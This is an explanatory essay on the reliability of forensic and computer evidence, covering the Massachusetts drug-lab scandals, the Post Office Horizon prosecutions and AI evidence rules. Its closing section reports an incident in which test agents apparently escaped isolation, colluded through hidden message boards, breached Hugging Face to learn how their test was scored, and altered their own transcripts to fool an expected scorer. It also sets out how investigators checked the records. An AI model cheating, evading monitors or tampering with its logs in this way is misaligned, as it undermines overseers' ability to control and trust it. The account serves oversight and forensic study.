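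The majority kept individual review but changed what happened if nobody acted. Each district attorney had 90 days to review the list and move to dismiss every case they would not or could not prosecute again. To keep a conviction, they had to certify that they could prove what the drug was without Dookhan's certificate or testimony. A retest, a positive field test by police, or a specific admission the defendant made before Dookhan signed the certificate would be enough.

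Anyone whose conviction the prosecutors kept would receive a clearer notice, and a free lawyer if they could not afford one. If the public defenders could not find a lawyer within 60 days, a judge could dismiss the case without prejudice. The prosecutors had to pay for the notices, and the court said they could reduce the bill by keeping fewer convictions.

New Jersey had done something similar after a police officer falsified a breath test. Its supreme court made prosecutors identify the untainted evidence in three drunk-driving cases. Later, after a separate review, a federal judge ordered 151 convictions reversed.

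The Suffolk County District Attorney (2017) welcomed the *Bridgeman* decision as confirmation that prosecutors were best placed to assess their own cases. Prosecutors filed their letters on the deadline, 18 April 2017, although Hines had predicted that they would miss it. The court acted on the letters in a *Declaratory Judgment* (2017). Prosecutors gave up more than 21,000 cases, most of the cases on the lists.

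Individual review had therefore led to something close to the wholesale dismissal the court had refused to order. After the decision, a conviction that would previously have stood unless the defendant took action was dismissed unless a prosecutor thought it worth defending and could support it with other evidence. This change probably mattered more than the presumption of misconduct, which had been available for three years and had helped relatively few people.

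### Retesting the drugs

Unlike a log entry, a drug sample can be tested again, and the Inspector General's office tried this on a fairly large scale. Its investigators looked for samples that the Hinton laboratory had run through its instrument more than once, with conflicting results. They covered all the chemists, not only Dookhan, and identified 3,980 samples for retesting.

They then removed most of these:

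| Reason for removal | Samples |
|---|---|
| Destroyed, already retested or otherwise unavailable | 1,029 |
| Checked with a handheld device, which agreed with the laboratory | 739 |
| Residues that the first tests might have used up | 679 |
| No conviction or other adverse outcome for a defendant | 841 |
| Steroids whose results did not really conflict | 47 |

That left 645. Ninety-six police departments sent in samples between April 2014 and October 2015, and an independent laboratory in Pennsylvania tested 609. The Inspector General's office wrote that retesting every Hinton sample, or even every one on its own list, would have cost too much.

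The outside laboratory found the same substance as Hinton in 551 samples, and that substance plus others in another 34. It found a different controlled substance in seven and no controlled substance in 11. In the remaining six, one method detected the drug Hinton had reported but a second did not confirm it. The office concluded that testing errors were not widespread.

The 18 samples with a different result or no drug make up about 3% of the total, but this is not an estimate of how often Dookhan's certificates were wrong. The investigators chose samples from the whole laboratory because of conflicting results, and left out those that were missing or used up. Some of the 18 may have innocent explanations. One tablet had probably degraded, and in another case a chemist appears to have identified the drug correctly before someone typed the wrong name on the certificate.

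A retest that matches the original result does not show that a chemist did the original test. If Dookhan correctly guessed that a white powder was cocaine, the retest will confirm her certificate even though she never tested the powder. The match is useful evidence about the drug, but it does not show whether the defendant would have pleaded guilty had they known of her misconduct. The Hinton laboratory had also wrongly classified two substances as illegal under Massachusetts law, and identifying them again would not reveal that error.

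A retest is much less useful if the chemist tampered with the sample being retested. Suppose a bag contains no cocaine, and the primary chemist adds some only to the small portion that goes to the secondary chemist. A retest of the rest of the bag will expose the false result. But if the chemist adds cocaine to the bag itself, an honest laboratory will find cocaine. The Pennsylvania laboratory used a more sensitive method than Hinton's, but that would only make it more likely to detect the added drug.

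Dookhan had admitted to contaminating samples, and as primary chemist she had custody of the whole sample, so there was a serious possibility that she had corrupted the drugs as well as the certificates. In its brief, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued that a ban on new prosecutions would spare courts from deciding whether she had. The majority's argument against wholesale dismissal relied partly on retesting, which was weakest in cases where the sample itself might have been contaminated. A field test done by police before the drugs reached the laboratory would be better evidence, although field tests are usually less precise.

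### Farak and the rest of the Amherst laboratory

Sonja Farak also began at Hinton, in 2003, but moved the next year to a smaller state laboratory in Amherst, where she worked until her arrest in January 2013. *CPCS v. AG* (Marx, 2019) gives a detailed account of the case. Marx represented some of the people who sought to have the convictions dismissed, but he cites the court's opinion throughout.

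Soon after arriving in Amherst, Farak began taking the laboratory's standards, the known drugs that chemists compare evidence against. Over several years she nearly used up the methamphetamine standard. By 2009 she had also stolen ketamine, cocaine and ecstasy, and then she began taking from the samples that police had sent in. At her worst she was using drugs every day. In later years she altered inventory records and tampered with samples assigned to other chemists.

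At first the state assumed that her misconduct had begun about six months before her arrest. Investigators had found counseling records in her car showing that she was abusing drugs in 2011, but two assistant attorneys general withheld them from defense lawyers. A judge who had not seen this evidence ruled that the misconduct began in July 2012 and affected only her own work. The defense lawyer Luke Ryan discovered the withheld evidence in November 2014, according to Musgrave's list of case documents.

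The incomplete record also affected the burden of proof. In April 2015 the Supreme Judicial Court refused to give Farak's defendants the presumption from *Scott*, because her misconduct did not appear to be as large in scale as Dookhan's. The court called for a thorough investigation, which led to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Investigative Report Pursuant to Commonwealth v. Cotto* (2016). According to Marx, the state's inquiries wrongly concluded that the work of other chemists was unaffected. In his *Memorandum of Decision and Order on Motions for Post-Conviction Relief* (2017), Judge Richard Carey found that the two prosecutors had committed a fraud on the court, but he too treated the damage as confined to Farak's own cases.

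The Committee for Public Counsel Services (2017) then took the dispute back to the Supreme Judicial Court. By this time the state had admitted that Farak had committed misconduct for nearly a decade, but the parties disagreed about which results were suspect.

| Who proposed or set the limit | Amherst results to distrust | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| District attorneys | Those Farak had signed | Her own misconduct |
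| Attorney General | The same, plus the whole laboratory's from June 2012 | Farak's claim about when she first tampered with colleagues' samples |
| Defendants' lawyers | All results from her time there | Misconduct by Farak and the prosecutors |
| Supreme Judicial Court, 2018 | Those Farak had signed, all results from 1 January 2009, and all methamphetamine results from her time there | Theft and tampering that worsened from 2009, and her use of the methamphetamine standard from 2004 |

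The court's choice is easier to defend than the Attorney General's, which depended on an uncorroborated statement by Farak. There was evidence that her behavior had become much worse around the start of 2009, although the exact day was chosen for convenience and doesn't mark a known event. The earlier start for methamphetamine also makes sense, because a colleague could have tested a sample honestly but relied on a standard that Farak had been taking from. Separate windows for different drugs let the court address this risk without rejecting every result since 2004.

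Justia's summary of *Committee for Public Counsel Services v. Attorney General* lists the same three groups. In October 2018 the court ordered all their convictions dismissed with prejudice. These defendants did not have to prove that they would have gone to trial, and prosecutors could not save a conviction by retesting the drugs.

Unreliable records were only part of the reason for the ruling. In *Bridgeman*, the court had reserved this remedy for misconduct that a new trial could not adequately address, and it had found no wrongdoing by prosecutors. In the Amherst case, two prosecutors had hidden evidence, so the ruling was partly a penalty for the cover-up. Some of the convictions it erased may well have been correct. Legislators can also overturn convictions in bulk, as the British Parliament later did in the Post Office scandal.

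The court had described the *Scott* presumption as a special rule for Dookhan's cases, but later applied it to about 27,000 people whose cases involved results from one model of breath-testing machine. The Boston Bar Association's *BBA Responds to SJC Decision in Committee for Public Counsel Services* (2018) put the number of dismissed Amherst cases in the thousands. By March 2019, Marx reported an estimate of more than 10,000 people, many of whom the state had not yet identified.

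## The Post Office Horizon system and computer records in court

In Massachusetts, defendants eventually benefited from a presumption that a chemist's certificate was unreliable. English courts presumed the opposite about computers, that they were working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. This presumption helped the Post Office prosecute subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of its branches, over money that was missing according to its accounting system, Horizon. Courts across the UK convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon.

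### From a shortfall to a prosecution

Horizon, which Fujitsu built and ran, recorded every transaction at a branch and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. The subpostmaster then counted what was there. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the standard contract made the subpostmaster responsible for the shortfall (House of Lords Library, 2024). According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2021), the Post Office held subpostmasters responsible even when they could not explain the loss.

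Subpostmasters had to submit accounts at the end of each trading period to keep their branches open, and Horizon gave them no way to mark a figure as disputed. If Horizon showed a shortfall and they could not find the missing money, they could pay it themselves, agree to owe it, or declare cash that was not there and hope the error would correct itself. A false declaration was a crime, even if the shortfall existed only in Horizon.

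The Post Office investigated and prosecuted many of these cases itself, although it was also the supposed victim. Josephine Hamilton ran a village branch in Hampshire where Horizon showed a shortfall of about £36,000. The Court of Appeal's *Josephine Hamilton & Others v Post Office Limited* (2021) records that the Post Office charged her with theft even though its own investigator had found no evidence of it. The Post Office dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting. Pleas like hers probably made Horizon look more reliable, since an outsider would have seen a growing number of people admit wrongdoing and few show a fault in the system.

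### The presumption that the computer was working

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered the requirement burdensome and ineffective, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then returned to an older common-law presumption, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarizes as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

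The presumption can be overcome. If someone shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was (EWI 2025). The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But a subpostmaster needed some evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to prove that Horizon was working correctly, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

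Seema Misra tried to challenge Horizon at her trial in October 2010. She had an expert witness, but her lawyers did not get all the Fujitsu records they asked for. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison. A few weeks before the trial, a Fujitsu engineer had written a paper about a fault that made the totals a branch saw differ from those in the central system. The same engineer gave evidence for the prosecution, and nobody told the defense about the fault.

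### What the High Court found in 2019

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, and more than 500 others sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser's High Court judgment in *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (2019), known as the Horizon Issues judgment, examined the Horizon system itself rather than any one person's accounts. He found that bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. The two sides' experts had counted between 12 and 29 bugs with strong evidence of a lasting effect on branch accounts.

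Fraser found that the original Horizon was not remotely robust, that its 2010 replacement was somewhat better but still had many faults, and that the version introduced in 2017 was much more reliable. An appendix, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the years in which each bug occurred. This helps show which faults could have affected a given account, but a bug may also have occurred in years when nobody reported it.

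One bug came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The subpostmaster was moving £8,000 in cash from the main branch to its outreach branch, a smaller service in another place. The screen did not clear after the subpostmaster recorded the cash as received there. The subpostmaster pressed the key again, and Horizon ended up recording four receipts:

£32,000 recorded − £8,000 received = £24,000 apparent shortfall

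Fujitsu then searched its data and found 112 similar duplicates since 2010, most of which had been corrected at the time. The main branch had sent £8,000 only once, so comparing the two sides of the transfer could expose this kind of error, but other bugs left no such record to compare.

The Post Office had long maintained that nobody could change a branch's accounts remotely. Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in the original Horizon without the subpostmaster knowing. They could also make an inserted transaction look as if it came from the branch. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, described this access in evidence. A Fujitsu witness at first rejected Roll's account but later had to correct his own statement. After 2010, some staff could still change the central database.

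Because Fujitsu's engineers could change branch records remotely, a transaction under a subpostmaster's name was not good proof that somebody at the branch had entered it. The Post Office denied that this remote access existed, so a defendant had no reason to ask who else had been making changes. The access does not show that Fujitsu caused any particular shortfall, since its engineers mostly used it to fix problems and a bug could produce a false balance without their involvement.

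Fujitsu had kept better records of Horizon's problems than the defendants knew. It maintained a Known Error Log, which described faults and how support staff should deal with them, and separate incident reports. Both were central to the experts' work in the litigation, though the Post Office at first resisted disclosing the log. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, stress the importance of a realistic case supported by careful evidence. They were the claimants' barristers, but Fraser was also highly critical of how the Post Office had presented its evidence.

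Fujitsu also held a detailed audit copy of each branch's transactions. The Post Office could request this data but in many prosecutions did not obtain or disclose it. Subpostmasters could not request it themselves. Fujitsu protected the audit files with checksums, which could reveal later changes to a stored file but not that Horizon had recorded the same cash four times before storing it.

### Hamilton and the 39 convictions

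In April 2021 the Court of Appeal considered 42 convictions from prosecutions between 2003 and 2013. As Solicitors Journal's *Going postal* explains, the court accepted Fraser's findings about Horizon. But it did not treat every conviction as unsafe just because the system was unreliable. It asked whether Horizon's data had been essential to the prosecution, with no independent evidence that money was actually missing.

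The court quashed the convictions in 39 cases. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose what it knew, so these defendants could not have had a fair trial. It also ruled that prosecuting them at all had been an affront to its conscience. Middle Temple's *Abuse at the Post Office* calls the extent of the disclosure failings remarkable and very concerning. The evidence included advice written in 2013 by Simon Clarke, a barrister working for the Post Office, who had learned of an instruction to shred the minutes of a meeting about Horizon's problems.

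The court dismissed the other three appeals because it decided that those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon. In applying this test, it gave little weight to guilty pleas. It overturned Hamilton's conviction even though she had pleaded guilty, because the only evidence of the missing money was the disputed figure.

### Why Parliament used a list of criteria

The test from *Hamilton* was careful but slow to apply, because someone had to appeal and a court had to work out how much of an old prosecution had depended on Horizon. Some files no longer existed, and many people did not want to go back to court. Early in 2024, Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little* put the number of quashed convictions at fewer than 100.

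Parliament then passed the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*, which quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May 2024. It covers a conviction if the Post Office or public prosecutors brought the case and the alleged offense meets five conditions:

1. It took place between 23 September 1996 and 31 December 2018.
2. It was theft, fraud, false accounting, handling stolen goods, money laundering or a related offense.
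3. The person was running a post office business or working in one at the time.
4. The allegation concerned that work.
5. The business was using Horizon at the time.

Nobody has to show that Horizon made an error, or even that the prosecution used its data. The dates run from the earliest pilots of the system until well after the introduction of the version that Fraser considered much more reliable. The period treated as suspect is deliberately wide, and is based on when branches used Horizon rather than when anyone could prove a bug.

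The explanatory notes to the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* say that officials should be able to apply the criteria without judgment or discretion. This was partly a constitutional precaution, because ministers would have been doing the work of a court if they had decided which convictions looked doubtful. The notes call the Act "unprecedented and wholly exceptional" and say it does not set a precedent.

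Critics objected that Parliament was overturning the decisions of independent courts, and that this could make it easier to do so again. The Act was also certain to clear some guilty people. In January 2024 the Post Office's chief executive told the government that the Post Office would expect to oppose more than 300 appeals. The Post Office had often been wrong about these cases, so this is a poor estimate of how many people were guilty, but it suggests that hearing appeals individually could have taken a long time. The government accepted the risk of clearing guilty people and required people to sign a statement of innocence before receiving compensation.

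The Institute for Government quotes a practical objection from the legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg that the law would clear hundreds of people without anyone knowing who they were. The Act requires the government to look for them, using sources such as police and court records and the Post Office's employment records. These records are less disputed than Horizon's balances, but people missing from all of them would have to come forward.

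The Act's fixed boundaries also left people out. It does not cover convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered, so someone who appealed early and lost could be worse off than someone who never appealed. The campaign website Post Office Scandal complained in *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act becomes law* that Scottish subpostmasters had to wait, although the Scottish Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024* (2024) followed in June. The UK Act omits cases brought by the government's benefits department. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported that the department had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters and that reviews of those cases were behind schedule. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026)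 reported that people convicted over Capture, an earlier accounting program, were still fighting objections to their appeals in June 2026.

The rule was still the better choice for most people with Horizon convictions. Reviewing each case reliably required records that the Post Office had withheld, lost or failed to gather, and the people waiting for a review were growing old.

### The English presumption in late 2026

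The 2024 Act dealt with past convictions but did not change the presumption. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming it in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti and two other peers proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Its text, in the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill*, would have brought back section 69. Chakrabarti said they aimed to prevent further miscarriages of justice, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a website's copy of the official record. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, supported the change in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) and argued that AI and deepfakes made it more important.

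The government preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases. In the March debate, published on Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish gave the minister the benefit of the doubt but complained that this approach left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that another minister, Lord Stockwood, spoke of bringing the issue to its "logical conclusion". As of late 2026, the presumption appears to remain in force.

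Bringing back section 69 would put the burden on the right party, but the Horizon cases give some reason to doubt it would be enough. After the section was repealed, Fujitsu employees kept using similar wording in witness statements to say that the system had been operating properly. A court learns little about the software from a standard sentence supplied by its operator. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, argues that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date for AI output.

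The scope of any reform matters for AI logs too. According to EWI, the ministry wants the reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captured or recorded. A monitor's verdict would clearly be covered. A transcript is harder to classify, since software generates it but its purpose is to record. If courts treated a transcript as a recording, the old presumption could still apply to it.

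### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, including any AI tool behind it, but does not clearly apply when someone presents AI output without an expert. In August 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published Rule 707 to extend the same standard to "machine-generated" evidence. The committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) mentions two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the rule.

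The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance the rule. According to its chair's report, Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, most commenters considered "machine-generated" too broad, and they disagreed about whether AI evidence should always need an expert. The committee's new draft covers only AI and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would also get advance notice.

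The committee planned to consult technology experts in the fall. LCJ, a group that lobbies on civil litigation rules, describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, proposes that courts treat AI statements as hearsay instead, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He writes that the federal proposal did not survive public comment. This is true of the 2025 text, but the committee kept its revised draft for further study.

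Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would probably not cover most agent logs, because it applies only to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A monitor's conclusion that an agent had behaved safely might qualify. A log entry showing that the agent sent a payment at 14:02 looks more like an ordinary computer record, which a party can already authenticate under Rule 902(13) with a certificate from a qualified person. Furman's report notes that such a certificate establishes authenticity but does not assure reliability.

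The notes to the draft come closer to addressing tampering. They tell judges to consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, but not who could have altered those records.

A working draft of another rule, 901(c), covers evidence fabricated by generative AI, including text, so it might apply to a transcript that an AI agent had rewritten. The party challenging the transcript would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fabricated. The other side would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Requiring the challenger to go first is sensible for a video that anyone can examine, but less fair to a challenger in roughly Misra's position, when only the operator has the server logs that would reveal the fabrication.

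### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act regulates records before any dispute arises, but its logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in certain products. The duties usually wouldn't cover an agent that handles refunds.

Article 12 requires that a system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act lists specific events only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. These systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result.

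Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 gives the same duty to deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Other laws can change the period. Six months would have been too short for Microsoft, which learned in 2023 of a key theft that may have happened in 2021 or earlier.

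Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident, such as a death or a serious breach of fundamental rights, to the authorities. It normally has 15 days after learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects some evidence, but only after an incident, and the provider whose system is under suspicion carries out the investigation.

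The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it applies to providers of high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect before those dates.

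None of these English, American or European rules requires logs to be tamper-evident or held outside the operator's control.

| Rule | What it requires | Closest it comes to protecting logs from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| English presumption | Nothing, until there is evidence of a fault | None |
| US Rule 902(13) | A certificate that the system produces accurate results | The certificate, usually from the party's own side |
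| Draft US Rule 707 | Proof that AI output is reliable | A judge may ask what the system keeps and deletes |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic recording of events | None |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Keeping logs for at least six months | A ban, in effect, on early deletion |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Reporting and investigating serious incidents | A limit on altering the system before telling the authorities |

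Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorized outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. A careful provider might protect the logs as part of this, but the article offers little protection against the provider itself. Unless technical standards or a regulator require more, a company could comply by keeping its logs in an ordinary file that its own administrators can edit.

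### Relying on an AI audit trail

Suppose a company accuses a contractor of approving £40,000 in false refunds. Its evidence is the log of the AI agent that paid them, in which every refund has the contractor's name beside the word "approved". The contractor denies approving them. In an English court, the company could start from the presumption that its computers were working, but it would have to show much more to make the log persuasive.

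The company would need to explain where the word "approved" came from. If its login system wrote the entry when the contractor clicked a button, the entry is fairly direct evidence of approval. If the agent wrote it, the entry is only the agent's account, and the agent may have misread a message or made the approval up. The company should be able to trace the entry to the program that produced it.

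The company would also have to identify everyone and everything that could write to the log, including its administrators, the software's supplier and the agent itself. Fujitsu's remote access shows why the company's word alone is not enough. A separate record of who changed the log would be better evidence, particularly if none of them could edit it. An anchor from before the dispute could then show that the entries had not changed since.

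Evidence about the software's faults is just as important, and harder for the contractor to get. The company should disclose error reports for the version in use at the time, including those held by the supplier, and say whether other customers have seen false approvals. If the supplier refuses to release its reports, a court has good reason to give the log less weight. A test showing that the agent is usually accurate would help, but it would not rule out an error in the disputed record, since Horizon also processed most transactions correctly despite its faults.

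Finally, the company would need evidence from outside the agent's system. Bank statements could prove that £40,000 left the account, which is more than the Post Office could prove against Hamilton. To show who approved the refunds, the company might have the contractor's messages, or records from a separate login service showing that the contractor was logged in at the time. Without such evidence, the contractor is in much the same position as a subpostmaster accused solely on the basis of the balance Horizon displayed.

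## OpenAI's agent records after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to use an internal server as a message board and began working together on ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

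Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and the company connected the two incidents the next day. Some of the agents had altered what their own transcripts recorded, so investigators had to work out what the agents had done from records the agents had partly been able to change.

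### The transcripts and the message board

Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They could ask for data but could not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they state that the report notes any redaction important to their conclusions.

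The team worked mainly with two sets of records. One was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. The other was a copy of the agents' main message board. It had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which the team pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

Having both was useful because each message on the board should also appear as an action in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. If the team could not find a message's author, a transcript was probably missing.

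The team discovered that the first transcripts it received were far from complete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team drew 100 messages at random from the board and found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, but could trace only three to an author. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

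OpenAI next ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. It gave the team 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The team learned only during this third visit that agents had succeeded in altering transcripts. If the team had accepted the original selection, it might have reported that the tampering attempts had all failed.

### Tracing 100 messages

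The team repeated the test on the larger collection with a new random sample of 100 messages. For each message, an AI program searched all the transcripts for the action that created it.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
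| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101. In the text, Wijk and colleagues count six partial matches instead of seven, so one message may appear twice.

In this test, they found an author for all but one message, so they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. They had the exact action for only 93 messages, so they estimated that the collection contained a little over 90% of the activity itself.

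The difference between the two figures comes from gaps within transcripts. An agent's working environment sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it. Both messages in the reset row came from one agent, which later reasoned about messages it had evidently written but did not remember sending. The team separately estimated, based on the length of the resets, that these had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity. Other transcripts stopped too early, as three messages appeared on the board between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the last entry in their author's transcript.

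Most of these gaps are probably innocent, although the team saw weak evidence that the agents' own experiments had caused some of the resets.

With a sample of 100, either estimate could be off by several percentage points, so the collection may well contain less than 90% of the activity. The estimates also apply only to the main board, which OpenAI believed carried at least 95% of the agents' unauthorized communication through the server. The team thought this plausible but did not check it carefully, and it knew that agents had also exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for mentions of the board, so an agent that helped with the attack without using the board could be missing from both sets of records.

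Other researchers later found more places where OpenAI's agents had communicated. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had used a largely dormant German-language wiki as a private message board for about two months, according to independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective. The Express Tribune (2026) carried a Reuters story about more than ten other websites that OpenAI's agents had used. These sites may have been unrelated to Hugging Face, so they do not contradict the estimates, but an estimate for one board is a poor guide to everything the agents did.

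Tracing can reveal a missing transcript but not a deleted message, because it starts from messages that are still on the board. To look for deletions, the team would have had to check whether each message in the transcripts was still on the board. For another purpose, it did compile a list of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts, far more than the board contained. It attributed the excess mainly to messages that agents had tried and failed to post, and partly to duplicates. That explanation is reasonable, but any deleted messages would also be part of the excess.

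### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available, so the team estimated them from points where an agent had happened to see the time, for example after asking its computer for the date. If a transcript showed 10:00 and then 10:20 ten steps later, the team would assume that each step took two minutes and date the fourth step to 10:08.

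The team tested this by hiding a known time and estimating it from the others. In about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the hidden time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together. Where known times were sparse, the errors could be much larger, and the largest was about nine hours.

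The tests also could not detect errors in the clock times themselves, so the team asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were moments when an agent had seen the time, and these were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. The sample was small and the exact times came from the company under investigation, but this was the team's only check against times recorded outside the transcripts.

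The times given by Wijk and colleagues closely match those in OpenAI's own technical report, which the team had not seen before publication. The team dates the discovery of usable Hugging Face credentials to about 9:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI dates it to 9:41. The team puts the first successful extraction of data from a Hugging Face server at about 4:40 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 4:38. This agreement is encouraging, though the accounts are not fully independent because each side drew on some of the other's work. They also disagree about how many credentials the agent found, with the team reporting two and OpenAI reporting 14.

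The transcripts may explain why two accounts differ on when the message board was first used. OpenAI says the first entry after the server was rebuilt appeared at 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put the first message on the main board at about 23:00. According to the transcript of the agent that started this board, it had discovered how to make entries about seven hours before it used one to ask for help. The 16:01 entry may therefore have been a test rather than a message meant to be read, a difference that a server log would not show.

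### The altered transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection. All the alterations they found were small, easily recognized tests. They saw no case of an agent using the technique extensively or to achieve anything beyond the test itself.

The true number is higher than 96. The team found those cases by having an AI model search every transcript, but the team knew of several altered transcripts that the search had missed, including one from the agent that had started the main board. An earlier search for deception had missed this kind of tampering completely.

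In their written reasoning, the agents fairly consistently said they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in tampering, and whenever the team saw an agent explain why, the agent wanted to fool this scorer, not a person. OpenAI had not actually set up a scorer that read transcripts.

Many agents also tried to remove evidence of cheating from their transcripts by editing or deleting earlier entries, but the team found no case in which this had worked by 13 July. Tamper-evident logging would have helped against such changes, but not against the alterations that succeeded, because those entries were already false when the software recorded them.

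OpenAI's report states that none of the tampering attempts the company observed had affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. The company may have meant different logs, or only attempts during training, the subject of the surrounding passage. But Wijk and colleagues thought that any scorer OpenAI used would probably have read the same transcripts they did. Neither report explains the discrepancy.

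### The missing intermediate cases

An agent skilled enough to alter its transcript without leaving a trace would not appear among the 96. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that such tampering is far beyond the small tests they found. If agents had been progressing toward it, some transcripts should contain intermediate cases, such as a longer alteration that left traces, and the team found none.

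The way the agents worked supports this argument. They improved their technique in stages over several days, announced each advance on the board and often copied one another. At least a dozen agents contributed, and their failures were easy to notice because a mistake could disable the agent's own run. They would have struggled to develop a much better technique without leaving behind unfinished versions and messages about them.

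However, the argument depends on the search's ability to find intermediate cases. Suppose it had an even chance of catching each one. The chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 1,000 if there were ten, but 1 in 4 if there were only two. These figures also assume that each miss is independent. If the search could not detect a certain kind of alteration, it would miss every example of it. The search had already missed some simple tests, and the team had not measured its detection rate for anything more subtle. The team could have done so by planting its own alterations in copies of the transcripts.

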